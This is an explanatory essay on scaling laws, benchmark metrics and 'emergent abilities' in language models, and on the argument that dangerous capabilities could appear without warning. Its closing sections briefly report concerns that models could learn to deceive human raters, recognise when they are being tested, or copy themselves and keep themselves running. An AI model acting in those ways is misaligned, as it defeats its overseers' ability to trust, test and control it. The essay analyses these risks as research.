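# Emergent abilities and whether dangerous AI capabilities can be foreseen

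## How language models are scaled and scored

Large language models are computer programs that produce text by predicting it a piece at a time, and for most of the past decade developers improved them mainly by making them bigger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and collects cases in which such abilities appeared abruptly. These cases raise the question of whether dangerous abilities could also appear without warning as models grow.

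An explainer by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that, at some size, suddenly becomes able to find and exploit critical flaws in software. Such a model would be harder to deal with than one that gained the ability gradually. Almost all the evidence for and against such sudden jumps comes as graphs of a score against scale, so it helps to know how both are measured.

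### Tokens, parameters and loss

A language model processes text in chunks called tokens, which are common words, fragments of rarer words, and punctuation marks. Its developers fix the vocabulary, the list of possible tokens, before training. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Their 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, about 1.4 per word. Given some text, the model estimates how likely each token in the vocabulary is to come next. To write, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

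The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, a very long list of numbers that start out random. During training, an algorithm compares each prediction with the token that came next and adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. Developers don't enter rules of grammar or facts by hand, which is why, as CSET points out, they have to test a finished model to learn what it can do.

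GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, can be estimated from those two figures. Kaplan and colleagues estimate six operations per parameter for each training token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. For GPT-3 that gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.2 × 10²³ operations. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the largest training runs have now probably passed 10²⁶, more than three hundred times as many.

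Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. For a single token it is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. Researchers average this over a large amount of text. The unit is the nat, named after the natural logarithm.

Raising e to the power of minus the loss turns the average back into a probability. A loss of 0.5 means that the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave the correct tokens was e^−0.5, or about 0.61. For example, a model that gave one correct token a probability of 0.9 and the next 0.41 has a loss of about 0.5.

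Real prose is much less predictable than that. A model that gave every token in a 32,000-token vocabulary the same probability would have a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.373, which *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses as the starting loss for one well-known set of models. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-3 had a perplexity of 20.5 on the Penn Tree Bank, an older collection of text. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so the loss was about 3.0 and the correct token typically got a probability of about one in twenty.

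### What a scaling law predicts

A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives loss as a function of scale. Kaplan and colleagues trained Transformers (the type of network used in nearly all current language models) with between under a thousand and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that, with enough data, loss fell as a power of the number of parameters N, following L = (N_c/N)^0.076, where N_c is a fitted constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The matching exponent for compute is 0.050, so ten times the compute reduces the loss by about 11%. These gains are small, but they continued over some eight orders of magnitude of compute. Brown and colleagues extended the trend by two more orders of magnitude with GPT-3 and smaller versions of it, and saw at most a slight departure from it.

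The formula has one obvious defect. It lets the loss sink towards zero, and no predictor could manage that, because text is partly unpredictable even to someone who knows everything about how people write. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a version with a floor to more than 400 models:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the unpredictability of the text itself, the second term is the added loss from having only N parameters, and the third is the added loss from training on only D tokens. A, B, α and β are fitted constants.

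Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute mostly to make the model larger, with 5.5 times the parameters and 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, and they built Chinchilla to test this. Chinchilla had a quarter of the parameters of Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, and used about the same training compute, but it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. The last column below uses the rule of six operations.

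| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

Twenty tokens per parameter has since become a rule of thumb, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats. This complicates graphs of abilities against scale, because "bigger" can refer to parameters or to training compute. Gopher has four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but used slightly less compute.

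Scaling laws are patterns that researchers have fitted to data. Nobody has derived them from first principles, and *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) calls the reason for the power law unclear. The laws also hold only for competently trained models. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and colleagues varied the hyperparameters, which are settings such as learning rate that researchers choose before training. They found no law when they tried 4 combinations at each model size, and got an accurate one only when they tried 256. Even then, small errors in the fit compounded as they extrapolated.

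The law's larger limitation is that it predicts average loss over a large body of text, while the score on any one task can change quite differently. Suppose that one token in a million in that text is the answer to a sum. If a model goes from very bad to excellent at sums, and its loss on those tokens drops from 5 to 0.1, its average loss falls by only about 0.000005. Doubling the parameters of a model with a loss of 2 lowers the average by 0.1, some twenty thousand times as much. A model could therefore learn arithmetic suddenly with no visible change in the loss curve. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, compare this to the weather, where a season's average is easier to predict than a given day.

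In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalysed existing data on task scores and training loss and found that a straight-line law fitted closely in only 39% of cases. More encouragingly, Mayilvahanan and colleagues reported in 2025 that models with the same training data and the same loss have the same capabilities, even when their size and design differ. Lourie and colleagues build their 2026 method on that finding. If it holds generally, loss determines what a model can do for a given set of training data, but the scaling law still doesn't predict which abilities go with a loss that no model has yet reached.

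### Benchmarks, tasks and metrics

Researchers measure abilities directly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a benchmark that recurs throughout this debate. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Each question has four options, so blind guessing gets 25% right on average, and a model at this chance level has shown no sign of the ability being tested. Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score roughly 90%.

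Some MMLU subjects have only 100 test questions, each with four options. Random guessing on a test that short produces between 17 and 33 correct answers about 95% of the time, so a model that has begun to learn a subject can score in that range for some time without anyone being able to tell.

Testers also have to get the model to attempt the task, because it has only been trained to continue text. Early researchers usually did this with few-shot prompting, in which they put several solved examples before the unsolved one and let the model continue the pattern, without changing its parameters. Brown and colleagues typically gave GPT-3 between 10 and 100 examples, and they contrasted this with zero-shot prompting, where the model gets an instruction and no examples. The MMLU prompt introduces a set of multiple-choice questions on a subject, shows up to five with their answers, then adds a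 new question and ends with the word "Answer". The testers compare the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D and count the most probable as the model's choice.

With this method, Hendrycks and colleagues got 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0% from GPT-3 models with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, and 43.9% from the one with 175 billion. The three smaller models' scores look like the result of guessing. The researchers also tested UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model with extra training on other question-answering datasets, which scored 48.9%. So the flat stretch of the GPT-3 curve applies only to those models with that prompt, and a model of similar size could do far better with different training.

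The prompt can also change the shape of a scaling curve. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, few-shot examples in a fill-in-the-blank format raised GPT-3's accuracy by about 10 points over zero-shot, to 86.4%, but cut the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20%. The few-shot curve is therefore much steeper than the zero-shot curve, though both show the same eight models.

A benchmark score depends on both the task and the metric. The task is what the model has to do, such as adding two numbers or translating a sentence, and the metric is the rule that turns its output into a score. For multiple choice, Brown and colleagues used the relative probability of each option. For translation and some free-form questions, they measured overlap with a reference answer. They also used exact match, which gives 1 for a wholly correct answer and 0 for anything else. With an all-or-nothing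 metric like this, scores can stay flat even as the model's answers get steadily closer to correct, and a well-known 2023 reply to the 2022 claims is based on that possibility.

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports MMLU results for three sizes of Chinchilla, scored first by the letter each model chose and then by the text of the answer it favoured. The models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters got 25%, 26% and 68% by letter, and 27%, 32% and 65% by text. The middle model is at chance by letter and somewhat above it by text, but under both rules scores rise steeply between 7 and 70 billion parameters.

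Lieberum and colleagues think that the 7-billion model knows some of the answers and cannot match an answer to its letter. To check, they built a set of questions that required no knowledge, only picking the letter beside a given token, and the 70-billion model alone beat chance on it. One could fairly object that they had changed the task as well as the metric, since choosing a letter is a small skill of its own. I don't think there is a clean rule for where one ends and the other begins, and

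 some quarrels about metrics turn out to be quarrels about which skill the test should isolate.

### Three horizontal axes

The graph's horizontal axis causes as much confusion as its vertical axis. Writers say that abilities appear "as models scale", "during training" or "over the past year", but these phrases refer to different experiments.

Most of the 2022 evidence comes from comparing fully trained models of different sizes. Brown and colleagues trained eight GPT-3 models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, so within that family compute rises with parameter count and either can serve as the horizontal axis. Across families, parameters and compute don't always rise together, as Gopher and Chinchilla show. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that no single quantity captures scale, and they plot some results against compute, some against parameters and some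 against perplexity. Such graphs also have wide gaps. GPT-3 has no version between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, a more than 13-fold difference, so a line drawn between those two points cannot show whether an ability appeared suddenly or built up gradually.

A second kind of graph follows one model through its training run. Kaplan and colleagues found that after an initial unsettled period, loss falls along a predictable curve, so the early part of the curve gives a rough forecast of the rest. Developers can also save copies of the model during training and test each one, which gives them many more data points than a handful of finished models would. Abrupt gains occur during training too, such as "grokking", which Ganguli and colleagues mention and researchers have seen on small algorithmic tasks. Because grokking is a sudden improvement partway through a single model's training,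 a comparison of finished models of different sizes could miss it.

The third axis is calendar time. Successive releases differ in size, data, post-training (further training after a model has learned to predict text) and the amount of computation they use for each answer. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from the last two. Their example is GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, but which does better on a range of benchmarks. On those benchmarks, a chart by release date would show scores rising between the two models, while a chart by training compute would probably show them falling.

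Anyone preparing for new capabilities still needs to know how quickly models are scaled up over time. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. A developer whose compute grew steadily at that rate would need around 19 months to go from the second-largest version of GPT-3 to the largest. In practice, compute grows in jumps, because developers train one large model, release it, and then start on another that may be many times larger.

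## What was called an emergent ability in 2022

The word "emergent" came into AI from physics. In 1972 the physicist Philip Anderson's essay "More Is Different" described how large collections of simple parts come to follow rules of their own. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) uses fluids to explain what he meant by "different". A molecular simulation of water has to track the position and momentum of every molecule, but an engineer can predict the flow from a few bulk quantities, such as mass and pressure. This short description starts to work at the larger scale, though not necessarily suddenly.

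Jacob Steinhardt applied Anderson's phrase to machine learning in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models* (2021). He was responding to Bommasani and colleagues, who had written about large models that developers train once and then adapt to many tasks, and had called behaviour emergent if it was "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed". Steinhardt thought this was closer to a definition of self-organising systems. He took emergence to mean a qualitative change in behaviour that comes from varying a quantity, as when ice melts as the temperature rises, or when GPT-3's arithmetic appeared over a 30-fold increase in model size.

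He treated sharpness as separate from emergence. He wrote that emergent behaviour often, but not always, shows up quickly at some threshold, and he called phase transitions the companion of emergence. In 2022 he again used "phase transition" only for the sharp cases. On this usage, an ability that grew slowly from nothing to mastery over a thousandfold increase in scale would still be emergent.

Wei and colleagues adapted their general definition from Steinhardt's 2022 version and combined ideas he had kept separate. Their definition requires only that smaller models lack an ability and larger ones have it, but they add that scores stay near chance up to a critical threshold of scale and then rise well above it, which they call a phase transition. They also present unpredictability as a consequence of the definition, because extrapolating from smaller models that all score at chance predicts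 only more chance scores. This rules out only one way of forecasting. Someone might still predict the ability from another measurement, such as the model's loss on the same task.

### The scores behind the claim

Ganguli and colleagues gave three examples, all from earlier work. On three-digit addition, GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters were right less than 1% of the time, while the 13-billion-parameter model was right 8% of the time and the 175-billion-parameter model 80%. On MMLU, every version of Gopher below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, little better than chance, and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. In program synthesis, a model writes code to solve a stated problem. The share of working programs written by a family of Google models rose from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase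 in size.

Some of these examples are stronger evidence of a sudden jump than others. The program synthesis score roughly doubled when the model roughly doubled in size, so it grew about in proportion to size. Graphs of this kind usually have a horizontal axis on which each equal step multiplies the scale by ten, which makes even proportional growth look like a long flat stretch followed by a leap. Addition is a stronger case. The 13-billion model scored 8%, so proportional growth would have given the 6-billion model about 4%, but it got 1% or less. Gopher's curve has an even wider gap between model sizes than GPT-3's, since Wei and colleagues list no version between 7.1 and 280 billion parameters.

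Wei and colleagues collected many more cases and gave the scale at which each ability first appeared. The table below shows some of them. LaMDA and PaLM are families of Google models with up to 137 billion and 540 billion parameters, respectively.

| Ability | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from writing out the steps of eight-digit addition, after extra training | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ | 40 million | LaMDA |
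| Recognising toxic comments | 1.3 × 10²² | 7.1 billion | Gopher |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | 2.3 × 10²² | 13 billion | GPT-3 |
| Gain from chain-of-thought prompting on maths word problems | 1.3 × 10²³ | 68 billion | LaMDA |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion | GPT-3 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | 3.1 × 10²³ | 175 billion | GPT-3 |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers | 5.0 × 10²³ | 280 billion | Gopher |
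| Word in Context | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 540 billion | PaLM |

The thresholds differ by a factor of about 28,000, so there was no single model size at which these abilities emerged. Two of the rows above are techniques rather than abilities in the same sense as the others. Wei and colleagues count a technique as emergent if it has no effect, or worsens performance, until a model is large enough. In chain-of-thought prompting, testers get a model to produce intermediate steps before its final answer. This beat ordinary prompting only from about 10²³ FLOP of training compute, or roughly 100 billion parameters, though developers have since got far more out of it. Similarly, fine-tuning LaMDA models to follow instructions made those with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, and helped only at around 100 billion.

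Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is the most instructive case because researchers had published an explanation of the failure before a larger model succeeded. With one example in the prompt, GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance even at their largest sizes. Brown and colleagues suggested that GPT-3's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed a model of similar size that would read text in both directions. PaLM then beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any such change. Within the PaLM family, the score jumped between 3 × 10²³ and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The flat scores over several orders of magnitude had therefore been very weak evidence about whether more scale would help.

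### BIG-Bench and its measure of breakthroughs

Most of the cases come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks by 450 researchers at 132 institutions. They chose tasks they believed to be beyond the models of the time. According to *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), whose author was one of the contributors, performance improved gradually and predictably on tasks that depend mostly on knowledge or memorisation, while breakthroughs at particular scales were typical of tasks with several steps or components, or with brittle metrics.

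Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, looking at the curve for each, to find out how common jumps were. The totals are as follows.

| How scores changed with scale | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Rose smoothly | 58 |
| Near chance until the larger GPT-3 or LaMDA models | 25 |
| Near chance until PaLM | 42 |
| Near chance for every model | 45 |
| Other (too noisy, unrelated to scale, worse with scale, incomplete) | 40 |

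Of the 210 tasks, 67, about a third, counted as emergent. Two of the researchers made these judgements together, and they acknowledge that "near chance" is partly subjective. They found no clear pattern in which kinds of task were emergent. The labels with the highest share of emergent tasks were analogical reasoning, word sense disambiguation, truthfulness, social reasoning and emotional understanding. Arithmetic and mathematics had a fairly low share, although arithmetic had supplied some of the first and best-known examples. This fits poorly with the summary that tasks with several steps show breakthroughs, and it means that in 2022 nobody could reliably tell from a task's description whether its curve would jump.

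The BIG-Bench team had a less subjective method, which assigns each task a number for "breakthroughness" and another for "linearity". *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) sets out both formulas. Take the models in order of size and let d be the difference between each model's score and the next one's. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest does. Then:

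Linearity = I / √(mean of d²)

Breakthroughness = I / √(median of d²)

The two measures differ only in that linearity uses the mean of the squared differences and breakthroughness uses the median. One very large step raises the mean a great deal but barely changes the median. Suppose five models score 2, 3, 4, 5 and 80. The differences are 1, 1, 1 and 75, and I is 78, so breakthroughness is 78 and linearity is about 2.1. If the scores had risen in equal steps from 2 to 80, both would be 4.

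The formula uses only the order of the models by size, not how far apart they are, and this weakness matters for all the evidence from 2022. If the developers of those five models trained three more to fill the last gap, and these scored 24, 43 and 62, the underlying relation between size and score would not change. But the median difference would become 18, and breakthroughness would fall from 78 to 4.3. A high value can therefore mean either that an ability arrives suddenly or that nobody trained a model in the size range where it was arriving.

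### Caveats in the original paper

Wei and colleagues raised several of the objections that critics later pressed, including that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress on long answers. To test this, they took the six BIG-Bench tasks they considered emergent for LaMDA and plotted loss on the correct answer beside the usual score. On all six, the loss fell with scale even among models that scored near chance. On the three tasks that required a written answer, the loss began to fall faster at about the scale where the score began to rise sharply.

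This result fits awkwardly with the definition, since something relevant was changing in models that supposedly lacked the ability. But it is weaker evidence of hidden progress than it first appears, because on the other three tasks, where the model chose between given options, the loss fell for wrong answers as well as right ones. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models gave less extreme probabilities, so they were less often badly wrong about any option. The average probabilities of right and wrong answers separated only at the scale where accuracy rose. Below that scale, the falling loss showed better-calibrated guessing and little sign that the models could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

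They also rescored three of the writing tasks with every metric that BIG-Bench supplied, including several that give partial credit for overlap with the reference answer, and the jumps remained. They concluded that all-or-nothing scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, especially as many emergent tasks were multiple-choice, where an answer has no parts that could earn partial credit. They had no complete explanation either. They suggested that a problem which needs a certain number of steps in sequence may need a network with at least about that many layers, and that answering factual questions without a reference source requires enough parameters to store the facts.

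Scale alone did not determine which models showed these abilities. PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3, with 175 billion, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, did not. It also used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and about half as much as LaMDA. The tasks include logic puzzles, reading comprehension from a graduate admissions test and question answering in Persian. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data, with more code and more languages, or that the way it split up numbers helped. Nobody ran the experiments that would separate these possible causes, because training such models repeatedly costs too much.

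The threshold for instruction following also fell. The first result put it at 68 billion parameters, but another team then got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. OpenAI later trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on human feedback, and human raters preferred its output to that of much larger models. Wei and colleagues therefore say that the scale at which an ability emerges is not a fixed property of the ability. Each figure in their table is better read as the scale at which one family of models, with its own data and prompts, first passed one test.

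### Four meanings of "emergent"

People have used "emergent" for at least four different claims about an ability: that nobody designed it in, that nobody trained the model for it, that it appeared sharply, and that nobody could have predicted it. One of these claims can be true of an ability when the others are false.

Bommasani and colleagues used "emergent" to mean "not designed in." That describes almost everything a language model does, so it is a poor way to pick out a special class of abilities.

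"Not trained for" is a stronger claim, and Wei and colleagues make a version of it when they say that pre-training does not explicitly include the tasks in their few-shot tests. The claim is hard to check because a model that learns to predict hundreds of billions of tokens of web text also learns to predict any worked sums, translations and quizzes in that text, and outsiders can seldom search it to count them.

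Sharpness describes the shape of the curve, which testers can measure if they have enough models of different sizes, while unpredictability depends on what the forecaster knows and which method they use. Sharp changes can be easy to foresee. Ice, for example, melts abruptly at a known temperature. An ability might also improve slowly but go unnoticed because nobody thought to test for it. Sharpness isn't a guide to importance either. Wei and colleagues mention that GPT-3 set new records on two question-answering benchmarks, beating systems built for them. Its curves there were smooth, so these abilities didn't count as emergent.

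The CBS programme *60 Minutes* ran these senses together on 16 April 2023, in a broadcast of interviews with Google executives. In the published transcript, CBS News' *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?* (2023), the narrator describes "emergent properties" as skills that AI systems teach themselves and that nobody expected them to have. His example is a Google program that adapted "on its own" when prompted in the language of Bangladesh, which, he said, it was not trained to know. James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google, added that after very little prompting in Bengali it could translate "all of Bengali". Quartz then repeated as fact that a Google system had taught itself the language. A CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the program was PaLM.

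Google's own paper on PaLM contradicted the narrator. BuzzFeed News reported that Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face who had co-led Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that the paper lists Bengali as 0.026% of the training data. PaLM was trained on 780 billion tokens, so if the percentage counts tokens, about 200 million of them were Bengali. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, asked what "all of Bengali" meant and how anyone had tested it.

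Google replied that it had never denied training PaLM on Bengali. Its spokesperson, Jason Post, said the model had learned basic sentence completion in many languages, including Bengali, but Google had not trained it to translate or answer questions. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, had made a more careful claim than the programme's when he demonstrated PaLM in 2022. He said its training data had included no parallel sentences in Bengali and English, meaning the same sentence in both languages.

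The four senses give different verdicts on this case. Nobody designed the ability in, but that is equally true of PaLM's English. The claim that PaLM was not trained to know Bengali is false. Google may not have deliberately trained it to translate Bengali, but Pichai's stronger claim is about what the training data lacked. To confirm it, someone would have to search 780 billion tokens for dictionaries, bilingual web pages and language lessons. The programme showed no smaller models for comparison, so it gave no way to judge whether the ability appeared sharply with scale. The result evidently surprised some people at Google, but a person who knew that the training data included both languages would have had some reason to expect it. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that answering questions in Persian took both PaLM's training data and a model of at least 62 billion parameters.

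### Whether the word is justified

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not to be confused with Margaret Mitchell), also criticised the broadcast and wanted a journalist to review it as an example of how not to cover AI. Two years later, she and the two Krakauers criticised claims about emergence in language models more generally. They sort these claims into sudden improvements with scale, abilities that nobody trained for, and internal "world models" that form as a by-product of predicting text. They argue that the first two kinds assume that the ability is new and general, does not come from memorised training data or some other shortcut, is absent in simpler models, and is unexpected given the training data and the size of the model. They write that "none of these assumptions has been conclusively verified".

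Wei and colleagues' work bears mostly on the assumption that simpler models lack the ability, and their own caveats weaken that assumption. Loss was already falling in smaller models, and on 14 tasks a smaller model did what larger ones couldn't. The assumption about memorisation is harder for outsiders to test because developers rarely disclose their training data. Krakauer and colleagues add that researchers later found several supposedly emergent abilities to be fragile or narrow.

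They would prefer to keep the word for something closer to Anderson's meaning. On their account, an ability is emergent only if the network has formed a simpler internal description of its subject and uses it, as fluid dynamics describes a fluid without tracking its molecules. A possible example they give is OthelloGPT, a network trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found what looked like a representation of the board inside it. That study did not increase the network's scale, and a later one suggested that the network had instead learned many separate rules of thumb.

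By this standard, a jump on a benchmark is little evidence of emergence. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that doesn't work until its last component is in place. Its performance then jumps, but nothing has emerged in their sense. They also question the comparison with phase transitions, because the temperature of water is one number, while the "scale" of a language model stands for billions of adjustable parameters and an enormous collection of text.

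The philosopher Vladimír Havlík defends the word "emergent" in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025). He argues that emergence concerns how a whole relates to its parts, so disputes about metrics and loss thresholds are irrelevant to it. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic that researchers understand completely. But a network's ability to recognise cats belongs to no single neuron or layer, and in practice nobody can derive it from what the individual neurons do. Neural networks are also nonlinear, which makes them sensitive to tiny changes. Havlík cites an experiment in which altering one parameter by about one part in ten billion at the start of training changed the result as much as choosing new starting values for every parameter. He concludes that neural networks belong with the complex systems that physicists, chemists and biologists already call emergent.

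Havlík and his opponents agree that a sudden jump is not what makes an ability emergent. They differ over how much evidence from inside the network the word requires, and Krakauer and colleagues ask for much more than Havlík does. His argument for using the word is reasonable as philosophy, but it offers little help in predicting what the next model will be able to do. An ability that improved by one percentage point with every doubling of compute would be just as much a property of the whole network as one that appeared suddenly. And being unable to derive an ability from the behaviour of single neurons doesn't prevent anyone from forecasting it from the scores of smaller models, just as engineers could predict the behaviour of steam long before anyone could track its molecules.

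## The argument from emergent abilities to unforeseen danger

Three-digit addition worries nobody. The 2022 findings mattered outside the field because people inferred from sudden gains on harmless tasks that sudden gains on harmful ones could follow. Pieces of this inference appeared between 2021 and 2023 in essays, an open letter, a company's account of its own model and several policy papers, though no author laid out every step. In order, it has four premises and a conclusion:

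1. Abruptness: some abilities appear abruptly as developers scale models up.
2. Forecasting: nobody can forecast the appearance of these abilities from smaller models.
3. Danger: dangerous capabilities, such as skill at attacking networks or designing weapons, can be of this kind.
4. Testing: ordinary tests may miss such a capability before the model's release.

Therefore a dangerous capability may arrive unannounced.

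### Who asserted which premise

Steinhardt wrote in October 2021, before anyone had collected examples systematically. He expected new behaviours to emerge routinely, and some to appear "quite suddenly". He thought that hacking ability could enable new forms of misuse before anyone had time to respond. He also worried about autonomous weapons and about AI systems that deceive people. He expected deception mainly because developers increasingly train models on human ratings, which can reward a model for fooling the raters, and a more capable model would be better at it. So he asserted the abruptness and danger premises, but he also forecast one of the dangers, deception, from the way models are trained.

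He was replying to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), in which Bommasani and colleagues gave three reasons why the capabilities of such models are hard to forecast, only one of which involves scale. People apply the models to tasks that nobody listed in advance. The models' capabilities "grow and change in unexpected ways as models scale". Even a finished model is hard to characterise, because small changes to a prompt can matter a great deal. GPT-3, for example, is much better at addition when the numbers have commas in them. Nobody can try every prompt, so it is hard to be certain that a given task is beyond a model, and Bommasani and colleagues called this a major challenge for reasoning about catastrophic risk.

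Ganguli and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, explicitly extended the argument from harmless abilities to harmful ones. They conceded that their examples of abrupt gains were "relatively anodyne", but said that harmful abilities might emerge at scale without existing in smaller models, and "may be difficult to anticipate". They gave no example of a harmful ability that had increased abruptly.

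They illustrated harm mainly through a different problem, that these models accept any input. The video game AI Dungeon used a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for fantasy role-playing, and players found inputs that got it to discuss any topic. In their own experiment, Ganguli and colleagues had language models predict who would reoffend, using data on more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They don't think anyone should use a language model for this. They chose it as a flagrant case of a harmful ability that can emerge "quietly", since a developer who never asks such a question won't notice that the model will answer it.

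OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes a system card, published that March, which describes the model's risks and the tests OpenAI ran. The card has a section headed "Potential for Risky Emergent Behaviors", but its account of the testing is more useful evidence. From August 2022 OpenAI recruited outside experts in fields including chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity and nuclear risk to probe the model. It chose these fields partly because earlier systems had shown risks in them and users were taking an interest in them. OpenAI acknowledged that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks that academics and AI companies already had in mind, and that the testing was "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". Testers who start from known risks are more likely to find another risk of a known kind than a new one.

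The argument reached its largest audience that same month through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that now has more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They described a race towards "ever-larger unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities", and wrote that no one, not even the systems' creators, could "understand, predict, or reliably control" them. This is the strongest form of the forecasting premise, and they gave no specific evidence for it. The letter's notes list twelve works to support the claim that AI poses profound risks, but neither of the 2022 papers on abrupt abilities is among them.

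Samuel Bowman, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, gave a fuller version a few weeks later in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023). He argued that models get predictably more capable as developers spend more on them, while specific important behaviours emerge unpredictably as a by-product. To support the first claim, he noted that OpenAI had accurately forecast an overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together took about 0.1% of the final model's resources. For the second, he relied on Wei and colleagues' curves. A laboratory that trains a larger model is therefore "buying a mystery box". It can be confident of getting valuable new abilities, but it can't say with much confidence which ones, or what it will have to do to release them responsibly.

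Bowman also asserted the testing premise, writing that no known evaluation could rule out another surprise like chain-of-thought prompting, which came to light several months after GPT-3's public release.

In May 2023, 21 researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes turned the danger premise into a list. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, named nine dangerous capabilities:

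- cyber-offence
- deception
- persuasion and manipulation
- political strategy
- weapons acquisition
- long-horizon planning
- AI development
- situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it)
- self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running)

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" (2023) warned that developers could train models with skills such as weapons design "without actively seeking these capabilities". It defined extreme risks as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, or a comparable disruption of social and political order.

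In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues named this argument the Unexpected Capabilities Problem in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They wrote, "Dangerous capabilities can arise unpredictably and undetected, both during development and after deployment." They gave three reasons. Specific abilities can improve suddenly while overall performance improves smoothly. A model could be good at so many different tasks that nobody can test them all. And people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, by fine-tuning it, connecting it to tools such as search engines, or prompting it differently. They concluded that there was "no rigorous method" for reliably predicting, before training, whether a model would have dangerous capabilities.

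### How far the 2022 evidence reaches

Later writers could state the argument in passing. Schuett (2023) writes in one sentence of *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that new capabilities emerge "unintentionally and unpredictably" with scale and that some of them might be dangerous. He cites Ganguli and colleagues and Wei and colleagues for the first claim. For the second, he cites Shevlane and colleagues and a later paper on testing for dangerous capabilities. He notes in a footnote that some researchers doubt that emergence is a fundamental property of scaling.

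But Shevlane and colleagues had cited the same two papers from 2022 for the claim that models gain abilities their developers don't expect. The references lead back to the same curves, which show performance on sums, quizzes, word puzzles and short programs.

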